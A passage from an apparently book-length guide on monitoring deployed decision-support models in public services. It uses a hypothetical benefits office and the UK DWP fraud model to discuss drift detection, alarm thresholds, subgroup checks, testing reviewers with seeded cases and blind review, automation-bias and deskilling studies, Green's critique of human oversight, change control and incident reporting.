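One response is to use a substitute for the true outcome. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a project in which a language model reads radiologists' reports, extracts the diagnoses and compares them with an imaging AI's predictions. The benefits office could similarly use a language model to sort complaints by the error they allege. But these substitutes can be wrong too, so somebody needs to check a sample of them.

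A harder problem is that the office learns some outcomes only for certain people, since claimants who are wrongly refused may never appeal. Suppose 30 of the office's 200 daily refusals are wrong and one in ten of those claimants appeals and wins, so there are three successful appeals a day. A new fault then causes another 30 wrong refusals a day among recent immigrants, only 3 percent of whom appeal. Wrong refusals double to 60 a day, but successful appeals rise only from three to about four.

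Random re-examination avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on who complains. Each day, senior caseworkers could take ten refusals and ten grants at random and decide them again, without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. At 15 minutes each, this would take five hours a day, or about 3 percent of the caseworkers' time. After 20 working days, they would have re-decided 200 refusals. If 15 percent of refusals are wrong, they should find about 30 errors, and if the rate has doubled, about 60. They would also need to contact some claimants, since a missing document can make a wrong refusal look right.

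The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to new claimants. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), staff review the requests that the model scores as high risk and a random sample of those it scores as low risk. The staff do not see the score or know that the model selected the case.

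In 2024–25, DWP found the model 2.9 times as effective at identifying fraud as a comparison sample that combined high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". DWP presumably took the same fraction of each group or weighted the results, because with equal numbers and no weighting, half of the sample would be high-risk requests and the ratio could hardly exceed two. DWP did not publish the fraud rate among low-risk requests, which would indicate how much fraud the model misses.

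DWP also counts a high-risk flag as correct if staff refuse the payment, so a mistaken refusal makes the model look more accurate. DWP told MPs in December 2025 that staff had rejected about 7,000 high-risk requests over three years. If 5 percent of those rejections were wrong, about 350 people would have been wrongly refused. The problem may soon matter more, because DWP is testing another model to select existing claims for review, as International Business Times UK reported in *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

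### When decisions change the data

Treating staff decisions as the correct answers can make a workflow appear to improve as it gets worse. In the earlier figures, the model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 claims a day. When caseworkers catch 60 of those errors and wrongly override 18 correct recommendations, they agree with the model on 92.2 percent of claims and make 58 wrong decisions. If they catch only ten errors and still wrongly override 18 correct recommendations, agreement rises to 97.2 percent and wrong decisions rise to 108. An analyst measuring the model against their decisions would report that it had become more accurate.

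An intervention can also change the outcome. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that when a warning succeeds, people act to prevent the predicted outcome, which makes the prediction false. Suppose the benefits office uses a model to predict which claimants it will overpay, and caseworkers phone everyone the model flags to check their earnings. Of 100 flagged claimants, the office would have overpaid 40, but the calls prevent 30 of those overpayments. The office then records only ten overpayments, so the model appears to have been wrong about 90 claimants.

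If the vendor retrains the model on these results, the model will rate such claimants as low risk, the calls will stop and the overpayments will return. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this effect for models that predict which patients will return to hospital, and warns that repeated retraining can make a model's predictions swing back and forth. Some of the VA's false alarms may have a similar cause, if palliative care kept veterans out of hospital.

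To avoid the problem, the analyst needs some cases that the model did not influence. The office could hide the recommendation for 20 random claims a day and have caseworkers decide them unaided, which would take about two extra hours of work. It could also skip the phone calls for a few randomly chosen claimants, though this would expose them to overpayments that the office could have prevented. In a hospital, withholding help from high-risk patients would usually be unacceptable. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) discusses the choice between such experiments and ordinary records. The analyst can sometimes answer the same question from records, but only with further assumptions about why some people received help and others didn't.

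*Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) shows that a change in how people make decisions can alter a model's error rates for different groups, even if the model stays the same. The analyst should therefore recheck these fairness measures after the office changes its procedures, as well as after a software update.

### Setting thresholds and deciding what an alarm triggers

The starting point for setting a threshold is normal variation, because a threshold that is too tight produces so many false alarms that people stop responding, and one that is too loose lets harm continue. If the model recommends refusing 20 percent of 1,000 claims a day, the daily number of recommended refusals will usually fall between about 175 and 225 by chance. If the analyst used limits this tight for 40 measures, she could expect about two false alarms a day. Widening the limits to 162 and 238, and the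 others in proportion, would cut this to about one every nine days. Real claims vary more than this calculation assumes, for example between Mondays and Fridays, so she should check the limits against the baseline data.

Daily limits miss small, lasting changes. If proposed refusals rose from 200 to 215 a day, the count would stay within the limits on most days. Over 20 days, however, the rise would add 300 proposed refusals, more than five times the normal variation for that period. The analyst can therefore check daily figures for sudden faults and monthly totals for small, lasting ones.

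She also has to decide in advance what each alarm triggers. The office might start with these rules.

| Measure | Normal level | How often to check | Alarm | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed refusals | 200 a day | Daily | Below 162 or above 238 | The analyst breaks the figure down by type of claim the same day |
| Results for 50 stored claims | No changes | Every night | Three or more changes | The contract manager asks the vendor whether it has updated the model |
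| Agreement rate | 92 percent | Weekly | Below 91 or above 94 percent | The analyst compares caseworkers' first judgments with their final decisions |
| Wrong refusals in the re-examined sample | 15 percent | Monthly | Above 23 percent | Within two days, the executive owner suspends the affected recommendations or gives the compliance officer written reasons for not doing so |

The agreement rate needs an upper limit as well as a lower one. A rise can come from laxer checking or a better model, and only testing the reviewers or re-examining claims can show which. The last row requires written reasons because the executive owner has targets to meet and could otherwise wait for another month of data.

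US and European health authorities stress the importance of monitoring but don't specify how to detect a decline in performance, according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues for formal statistical tests, and cites a study that found post-launch monitoring plans for only 9 percent of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

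Few organizations seem to act on problems that monitoring could reveal, and monitoring is of little use if nobody has the time or authority to respond. In *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025) reviewed publications on 56 prediction models in clinical use and found that only 13 percent had been updated after launch. Some of the others may not have needed an update, and hospitals may not publish every update.

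### Monitoring small groups

Overall figures can stay normal while one group's results get much worse. In its assessment, DWP compared how often its model flagged different groups and how often staff then refused the payment, treating a ratio below 0.80 or above 1.25 as notable. The model flagged claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but those flags were only 0.58 times as likely to be correct. Claimants aged 66 and over were flagged at 49 times the rate of the same comparison group, with flags 0.23 times as likely to be correct. The model also flagged non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate of UK nationals, with flags about equally likely to be correct. DWP kept the model in use but decided to retrain it.

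DWP advised caution about the oldest group because it made up only 0.1 percent of the data. That is a good reason to doubt the exact figure of 49, but DWP's own test found the difference statistically significant, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Smaller gaps are hard to distinguish from chance variation. Suppose the benefits office receives 20 claims a week from fishing crews and normally refuses four of them. If the analyst sets an alarm at eight refusals, chance alone will trigger it about one week in 31. If she monitors 30 such groups, she can expect about one false alarm a week. Even if the crews' true refusal rate doubles, the alarm will fail to trigger in about four weeks out of ten. If she combines four weeks of claims and sets the alarm at 26 refusals out of 80, false alarms become rare and she will detect a doubling more than nine times in ten. But a sudden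 fault could then go unnoticed for most of a month.

For a group this small, reading the files may be better. A senior caseworker can read the four refusals each week in about an hour, and she may see from a single file that the model has treated a boat's fuel allowance as income.

An office may also not know which groups its claimants belong to. DWP analyzes a characteristic only if at least 70 percent of claimants have provided the information, and too few of the people its model flagged had answered the optional equality questions. Age was therefore the only legally protected characteristic it could check, which left out race and disability. An office could ask a random sample of claimants for the information and promise that caseworkers will never see the answers. It could also ask advice centers which groups are reporting wrongful refusals.

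## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

In the benefits office, the weekly alarm on the agreement rate goes off only if caseworkers follow the model on less than 91 percent or more than 94 percent of claims. They could make twice as many wrong decisions and still stay within those limits.

### Why the agreement rate proves little

Suppose the model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 claims, and caseworkers override 80 of its recommendations, 30 that were wrong and 50 that were right.

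| | Model right (900 claims) | Model wrong (100 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker agrees | 850 right decisions | 70 wrong decisions |
| Caseworker overrides | 50 wrong decisions | 30 right decisions |

The catch rate is 30 percent, and the false override rate is 50 out of 900, or 5.6 percent. The office makes 120 wrong decisions, 20 more than if it had followed the model every time. Yet the override rate of 8 percent looks reasonable, and a lawyer could cite it as evidence of meaningful human involvement. Caseworkers agree with the model on 92.0 percent of claims, almost the same as the 92.2 percent in the earlier example, where the office made only 58 wrong decisions. With 80 overrides, the office could make anywhere from 20 wrong decisions, if every override is right, to 180, if every one is wrong.

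This arithmetic assumes a yes-or-no decision, where overriding a wrong refusal always produces a correct grant. If caseworkers set an amount, they can replace one wrong figure with another. When the model proposes €310 for a claimant who should get €420 and the caseworker changes it to €350, the office should not count the error as caught.

The total of 120 also gives every mistake equal weight. If the 30 catches prevented wrongful refusals and the 50 false overrides led to overpayments, the office might reasonably prefer this result to following the model. The office should therefore calculate both rates separately for proposed refusals and proposed grants.

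A judge can often agree with an algorithm without being influenced by it, as a court experiment shows. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed 1,891 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In about half, chosen at random, the judge saw a recommendation based on a risk score and agreed with it about 75 percent of the time. In the other hearings, the judge's decision matched the hidden recommendation about 70 percent of the time. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only about six percentage points.

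### Seeded cases

To measure the catch rate, the office needs claims for which it knows the right answer. It places these claims, called seeded cases, in reviewers' normal work. Airport screening software similarly inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. The benefits office could take closed claims that the model got wrong, such as the one with the duplicate payslip, change the identifying details, and send them to caseworkers with the wrong recommendation attached.

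If caseworkers catch 15 of 50 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 30 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 19 to 44 percent. If they catch 60 of 200, the interval narrows to about 24 to 37 percent. Even the wider interval can be enough to show that review isn't reducing errors. With a false override rate of 5.6 percent, review reduces errors only if the catch rate is above 50 percent (nine times as high, as explained earlier), and the whole interval is below that.

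Fifty seeded errors are far too few to judge individual caseworkers, because each of the 20 sees only two or three. A caseworker who catches 30 percent of errors on average would miss all three about a third of the time.

Caseworkers need seven and a half hours to review 50 seeded errors at nine minutes each. Preparing the errors probably takes longer, since a senior caseworker has to check that each file looks real and has only one right answer. The office should also include some test files with correct recommendations, or caseworkers may learn to recognize test files and override every recommendation in them.

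The main weakness of seeded cases is that they cover only the errors somebody thought to plant. Caseworkers who catch every duplicate payslip might still miss misread foreign pensions. Frequent seeding can also make caseworkers more suspicious, which raises the measured catch rate.

The office should never attach a deliberately wrong recommendation to a live claim, because a caseworker who missed it could leave someone without rent money. Its software must stop seeded cases from producing letters or payments. Caseworkers deserve to know that the office uses seeded cases, but not which claims are seeded, and to hear afterwards what they missed. If the results affected their pay, they would have a reason to hunt for seeded cases instead of reading claims carefully.

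### Blind second review

When the senior caseworkers re-examine random claims to monitor the model, as described earlier, they also give the caseworkers' decisions a blind second review. This review can catch errors that nobody anticipated, including those that appear with drift.

Measuring the catch rate by blind review takes a lot of staff time. If the model is wrong on 10 percent of claims, senior caseworkers have to re-decide about 500 random claims to find 50 errors, which takes 125 hours at 15 minutes per claim. But those 500 claims also include about 450 correct recommendations, so blind review measures false overrides much better than seeded cases do. If caseworkers had overridden 25 of the 450, the 95 percent interval for the false override rate would be about 3.8 to 8.1 percent. With three overrides in 50 seeded claims, it would be 2 to 16 percent.

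Combining the two tests makes the conclusion less certain than it was from the seeded cases alone. With a false override rate between 3.8 and 8.1 percent, reviewers would have to catch between 34 and 73 percent of errors to correct as many as they introduce. The interval for the catch rate estimated from the seeded cases, 19 to 44 percent, overlaps with this range. Review is probably adding errors, but the office should collect another month or two of data before it says so to a parliamentary committee.

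Second reviewers also make mistakes, and even a few can distort the result substantially. If they wrongly decided a random 5 percent of 1,000 claims, they would mark 45 correct recommendations as wrong and five wrong ones as correct. The office would count 140 model errors instead of 100, and about 31 of them as caught, so a true catch rate of 30 percent would look like 22 percent. Having a third person settle every disagreement removes most of this distortion. A third person from the same office does not help if everyone there misreads the same rule, so someone from another region should re-decide a few of the claims.

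If a second reviewer finds a wrongful refusal, the office has to correct it promptly, even if the analyst would prefer to wait until the sample is complete.

### Showing or hiding the recommendation at random

Neither test can show whether the office would decide better without the model. To find out, the office can compare its decisions on ordinary claims with those on the randomly chosen claims where it hides the model's recommendation, as described earlier.

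Ben-Michael and colleagues used this design in Dane County, where the judge could release people on a signature or require cash bail. The recommendations made no significant difference to how often the judge decided wrongly. The researchers had to deal with a common problem, which is that nobody can observe whether a person who had to post cash bail would have offended if released on a signature. Randomization offers a way around it. The number of wrong decisions can be written as

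released people who offend + (all people who would not offend if released − released people who do not offend)

Nobody knows how many people would not offend if released, but random assignment makes their share about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when the analyst subtracts one group's error rate from the other's. The benefits office could use the same method, since it too learns little about the people it refuses.

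Randomizing claim by claim can still mislead, because caseworkers change as they use the model. A caseworker who decides a claim without a recommendation has already seen hundreds of recommendations on other claims. If this has made her less careful or less skilled, comparing the model against her unaided decisions makes it look better than it is. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behavior over time.

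They propose separating the immediate effect of recommendations from the habituation effect. The immediate effect is what happens when someone first sees a recommendation. The habituation effect is the further change from having seen recommendations all along, and the two add up to the total effect. Suppose that caseworkers who have never used the model make 110 wrong decisions per 1,000 claims, those seeing it for the first time make 58, and those who have used it for a year make 120. The immediate effect is 52 fewer errors, which is all a two-week pilot would have measured. The habituation effect is 62 more errors, so the total effect is ten more.

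Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which compares people who have just lost access to the algorithm with people who never had it. To estimate all of these effects, they randomize people instead of cases. Some always have access, some never do, and the others gain or lose it at staggered times.

In the benefits office, four of the 20 caseworkers might never see recommendations. At 15 minutes a claim, these four would together decide 80 fewer claims a day. With such small groups, one unusually good caseworker could also change the result, so the office would do better to run the test with other offices.

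Such a test is fair to claimants only while the office doesn't know which arrangement is better. The office should decide in advance how large a difference in wrongful refusals would end the test early.

### Times and reasons

The office already logs review times and reasons, so analyzing them takes little more than the analyst's time. The logs are limited evidence on their own, as the seasonal worker's record showed, but are more useful when combined with the other tests. If caseworkers who missed a seeded error never opened the payslips, the office might move the payslips to the top of the screen. If they opened every file and still missed it, they probably need training or more time.

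Because caseworkers record a first judgment before seeing the model's recommendation, the analyst can use the claims that senior staff have re-decided to calculate how often caseworkers who were initially wrong adopted the model's right answer, and how often those who were initially right kept their answer when the model was wrong. If both figures are high, the office's caseworkers can tell good advice from bad. This analysis involves close monitoring of staff, so the earlier precautions about codes and team-level figures apply.

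### What experiments with professionals have found

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with links to its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Physicians who were initially wrong adopted the model's answer in 64 percent of the cases where it was correct. Those who were initially right kept their own answer in 65 percent of the cases where the model was wrong.

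Physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the cited sources supported the model's wrong answer, but in only eight of 23 when they thought that at least one did. These numbers are small, and the study did not randomize the citations, so physicians who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to judge the sources supportive. Still, an office that adds links to a model's recommendations should test its reviewers with some wrong recommendations that have plausible links.

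People trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73 percent on diagnostic reasoning, against 85 percent for the others, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of each group consulted the model. Because the first group's average includes cases with sound recommendations and physicians who never consulted the model, reading a wrong recommendation probably lowered scores by more than the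 gap suggests. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it.

Experience protects people somewhat more. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives figures from the 2023 mammography experiment mentioned earlier, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80 to 20 percent for inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent for very experienced readers.

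Other studies found little sign of such deference. In a trial in routine care, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. This suggests that physicians copied little from the chatbot, but the trial didn't measure whether they would have noticed an error. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, found no evidence of over-reliance on risk scores. Judges override them often, and in one study the scores' influence declined over time. In another study, of 62 judges, some made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they picked out relevant details that it did not use.

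The most encouraging field result comes from a child protection trial reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). Teams of about five social workers reviewed 4,681 referrals and decided which families to investigate. For a random share of the referrals, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child's removal to foster care. Children in these referrals later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the others, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

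The teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their discussion notes suggest that the score led them to consider information it did not include, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. An agreement rate would not have captured this benefit. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but this estimate relies on modeling because the algorithm did not decide any referrals by itself in the trial.

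These results conflict partly because the studies measure different things. Experiments with planted errors measure what happens when the advice is wrong, and they make it wrong far more often than most deployed systems would. Trials with ordinary advice measure the net effect, in which many good recommendations can outweigh a few harmful ones. The same system can improve decisions overall and still do harm when its advice is wrong, as Chanda and colleagues found. Results also depend on what information the reviewer has. A social worker may know about a family's new lodger, whereas a physician in a written test knows only what the page says about the patient.

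The standard of comparison also varies. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, in which those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a newer trial in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but did not clearly beat the AI alone.

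This pattern is older than language models. In a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, participants who saw a risk score predicted reoffending better than those who didn't, but worse than the score itself. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, covering more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better than the people, but where it wasn't, the combination did better than either alone. Wilson and colleagues infer that better models may lead to worse outcomes. That doesn't follow directly, because a team can do worse than a very good model alone and still decide better than it did with a mediocre one.

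### Whether people lose the skill to check

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarizes the best-known evidence that using AI can erode the skills needed to check it, a 2025 study of colonoscopy in four Polish centers. In late 2021, the centers introduced AI that highlights possible polyps, and doctors then used it for some examinations but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

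The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall. The patients differed between the two periods, and the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. But the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so detection should have risen, which makes the result more convincing. Zhou notes that the rate of detecting advanced adenomas didn't change.

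Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Among the experienced doctors, the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters was 28.3 percent before AI and 27.2 percent after its removal. Among the inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI and was 36.3 percent afterwards, not significantly different from the initial rate.

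Timing may explain the conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once people work without AI again. The two studies also counted different things, and the Norwegian one was too small to rule out a modest decline.

A third study, from Japan, followed doctors for three years and found no decline in how well they performed without AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, cautions that it covered only one center and that developers of the AI system were on the research team. Doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

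If the Polish result is right, some trials that found AI helpful may have overstated its benefit, because doctors who use AI for half of their patients may do worse on the other half. Randomizing claim by claim creates a similar problem.

The benefits office is concerned with caseworkers' skill while the model is in daily use, so the Polish design is closer to its situation. The office can hide the recommendation on some claims and compare those decisions with the baseline from its silent-mode weeks. If unaided decisions get worse, it could have every caseworker work one day a week without recommendations, though nobody seems to have tested how much practice is enough.

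### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Of these, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasize human discretion, and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that most research contradicts this.

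The first approach is easy to evade by adding a token reviewer. The second relies on people to know which recommendations to override, but they often misjudge this. Some American judges departed from risk scores mainly to detain people recommended for release, and were often harsher with Black defendants. In London, police officers judged face recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. The third approach requires reviewers to understand the algorithm and avoid depending on it, but studies have found that explanations can increase trust in wrong output and that automation bias persists after training.

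Green's second claim, which follows from the first, is that requiring oversight that doesn't work makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about a risk score called COMPAS but allowed judges to consider it, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence can't improve sentencing.

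Oversight can also shift blame. A false face recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had himself put the system's error rate at 96 percent. Green holds the people who bought and deployed the system most responsible.

He proposes that an agency must justify an algorithm before using it, in two stages. In the first, it explains in writing why the use is acceptable, how much individual judgment the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little judgment and the algorithm is reliable, the agency can rely mostly on the algorithm. People should decide alone when the decision needs a lot of judgment and the algorithm is unreliable. They should also do so in mixed cases, unless experiments show that the algorithm improves their decisions. The agency would run these experiments in a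 laboratory, first with members of the public and then with its own staff, and plan how to monitor oversight after launch.

In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification and waits for approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. Green models this stage on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. None of the policies he examined required tests of people and algorithms together before launch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) makes a similar case for government fraud detection. He wants pilots and audits to cover how examiners use AI scores as well as how accurate the scores are.

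### Replies to Green

One reply is that oversight has purposes besides accuracy. Someone who loses her income may want to explain herself to a person who can change the decision, even if that person makes as many mistakes as the model. Sterz and colleagues treat reducing risk as the main aim of oversight but also accept others, such as autonomy and accountability. Green himself values decisions that respond to individual circumstances.

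Dignity and the right to contest a decision are good reasons to give claimants a hearing, but they do little to justify review by a caseworker who has nine minutes per claim and never speaks to the claimant. An office that justifies review on these grounds should measure whether its process serves them, for example by counting how many refused claimants spoke to someone with the power to reverse the decision, and how often that person reversed it.

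Another reply is that Green's standard is too demanding. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between detecting errors and achieving synergy, where people and AI together do better than either alone. Much of the evidence against oversight shows a lack of synergy, but reviewers might still catch the few most damaging errors. An office could reasonably accept some false overrides in return, but it would have to know which errors its reviewers catch, which the benefits office with 120 wrong decisions doesn't know.

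Better design can also raise catch rates. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial in which 72 physicians with AI training saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with planted errors in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgment of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95 percent interval, 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both aids together, so its results don't separate their effects. The rating may also help less with real errors than with planted ones, because different language models can share a mistake.

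Green accepts that design can improve oversight but doubts it can remove the problem, since agencies often adopt an algorithm because it outperforms the people who then have to check it. His doubt is strongest where reviewers have only the information given to the model. The child protection trial suggests that reviewers can add a lot when they have information the model lacks.

These replies weaken Green's pessimism more than his proposal, since the best evidence for oversight comes from the kind of testing he wants agencies to do. But the proposal has a gap, because a laboratory test before launch can't measure habituation or loss of skill, and the benefit in child protection emerged only in live use. Elected bodies could address this by granting temporary approval. They might let the benefits office use the model in one region for a year, on condition that it publishes both rates and stops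 if review adds more errors than it removes.

Even with democratic approval, claimants would still need equality law and a right of appeal, because a council may approve a model that wrongly refuses people whom most voters dislike.

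## Managing changes, incidents and wrong decisions

When a council approves the benefits office's model for a year, it approves one version, used by particular staff under particular rules, and any of these may change within weeks. The office therefore needs change control, which is a procedure for deciding which changes to test before they take effect, who approves them and how to undo them.

### Which changes need a new test

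Revalidation means retesting a deployed system on current cases. The test should match what a change could affect. A new version of the model can change its recommendations, while a new screen doesn't change them but can affect how many errors caseworkers catch.

| Change | Example | What to test again | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model or document software | The vendor releases version 4.3 | Recommendations on settled claims, then the catch rate | Executive owner |
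| Prompt | A new instruction tells an agent to request missing payslips "only if necessary" | The same as for a new model | Executive owner |
| Threshold | The model recommends refusal from a score of 65 percent instead of 70 | Errors among claims that score between 65 and 70 | Executive owner and compliance officer |
| Screen | The payslips move behind a link | Catch rate and false override rate | Analyst |
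| Staffing | The quota rises from 50 claims a day to 70 | Catch rate, false override rate and review times | Executive owner and compliance officer |
| Benefit rules | Parliament raises the savings limit | The right answers to the test claims, then the recommendations | Compliance officer |

The compliance officer has to agree to a new threshold or quota because either could help the executive owner meet her targets. Prompt changes are easy to overlook because they take a minute and require no programming. The instruction in the table is meant to save claimants some letters, but it could lead the agent to treat incomplete earnings records as complete.

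An office can't hold a meeting about every small software change, so the analyst could run each one overnight on 1,000 settled claims. If a change alters fewer than five recommendations, and none from grant to refuse, she could approve it herself. An urgent security fix might go in first and get the same test that night.

For larger updates, the office can run the new version alongside the old one without using its output. Suppose the two agree on 960 of 1,000 current claims. Senior caseworkers need to re-decide only the other 40, which takes ten hours at 15 minutes each. If the new version is right on 28 of them and the old one on 12, the update removes a net 16 errors per 1,000 claims. Two equally accurate versions would produce a split this uneven only about one time in 60. The analyst should still read the 12 claims that only the new version got wrong. If they are all wrongful refusals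 of people with foreign pensions, the office should probably reject the update or exclude those claims from it. This comparison can't find errors that both versions make.

Two caseworkers could then start using the new version, knowing that it is new, on a random share of the claims. The office should decide beforehand which results would make it go back to the old version, because people who have argued for an update can usually find a reason to keep it longer. It should also rehearse going back, because the old version might still apply last year's savings limit. Restoring the old version would not help claimants who have already received a wrong letter.

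### Approving future changes in advance

Full approval of every update becomes impractical if a vendor retrains its model each month. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for this problem in medical devices. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains that a manufacturer can include a plan for future changes in its first marketing application. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA issued the guidance in December 2024 and a newer version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

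A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists as the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. For monthly retraining, the benefits office's version might look like this:

- *Modifications.* The vendor may retrain the model on newer claims. The inputs, the threshold and the purpose stay the same.
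- *Method.* The office tests each version on 2,000 settled claims. The version must produce no more wrongful refusals than the approved model overall, and no more than two percentage points more in any large group.
- *Impact.* The model could learn from wrong refusals that caseworkers approved, so the training data includes only decisions that senior staff have checked.

A version needs a full review if it fails or uses a new input, such as the claimant's postcode. Otherwise, it goes live without further approval.

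Testing each version against the approved model, rather than the previous month's, avoids the moving baseline described earlier. The office still lacks one safeguard that the FDA's system has, an outside regulator who judges the manufacturer's plan. An executive owner who wrote and approved her own plan could set easy tests, so the council or another outside body should approve it.

Similarly, under Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning after its sale do not count as a substantial modification if the provider specified them in advance in the initial assessment and technical documentation.

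### When to suspend the model

The analyst's alarms can reveal a problem long before anyone knows its cause. The office should suspend recommendations even at that stage if they are causing harm that it can't easily undo and caseworkers are not catching the errors. A partial suspension is sometimes enough. If the fault seems to produce wrongful refusals, for example, the office can keep granting claims, hold the proposed refusals and continue existing payments while it investigates.

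In the larger version of the office, where ten caseworkers handle 3,000 claims a day, it may be impossible to suspend the model completely. At 15 minutes per claim, the caseworkers could decide only 240 a day without it. The savings in staff that justified the model have left the office with too few people to decide every claim by hand.

The office therefore needs to prepare a substitute for the model in advance. If an update introduced the fault, the quickest substitute is the previous version. The office could also use simple fixed rules to grant the clearest claims, such as those where tax records confirm an income far below the limit. For the rest, it could make provisional payments and check them later, if the law allows. Some people who don't qualify will have spent the money before the office finds out, so it should decide beforehand how much it will write off.

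Caseworkers can decide even 240 claims a day only if they can still work at their old speed. If software has prepared every income calculation for two years, a claim might take them 25 minutes unaided, and they would decide only 144 a day. Some may never have learned to do the calculation. The office may also have removed the caseworkers' direct access to the tax register or deleted the manual's instructions for working by hand.

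A regular drill would reveal such problems. One morning each quarter, three caseworkers could decide ordinary claims with the model switched off, and the analyst could compare their speed and errors with the figures from before launch. The drill might also show, before a real suspension, that the case software won't print a decision letter without a score from the model. The ten caseworkers who moved to other jobs could take part too, since they are the obvious people to call back.

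### Reporting serious incidents

Some faults also trigger a legal duty to report. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products on sale. A serious incident is an event or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

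The law firm Jones Walker (2025) gives the reporting deadlines as two to 15 days, depending on the incident's type and severity. Providers generally have 15 days after learning of an incident, but only ten for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

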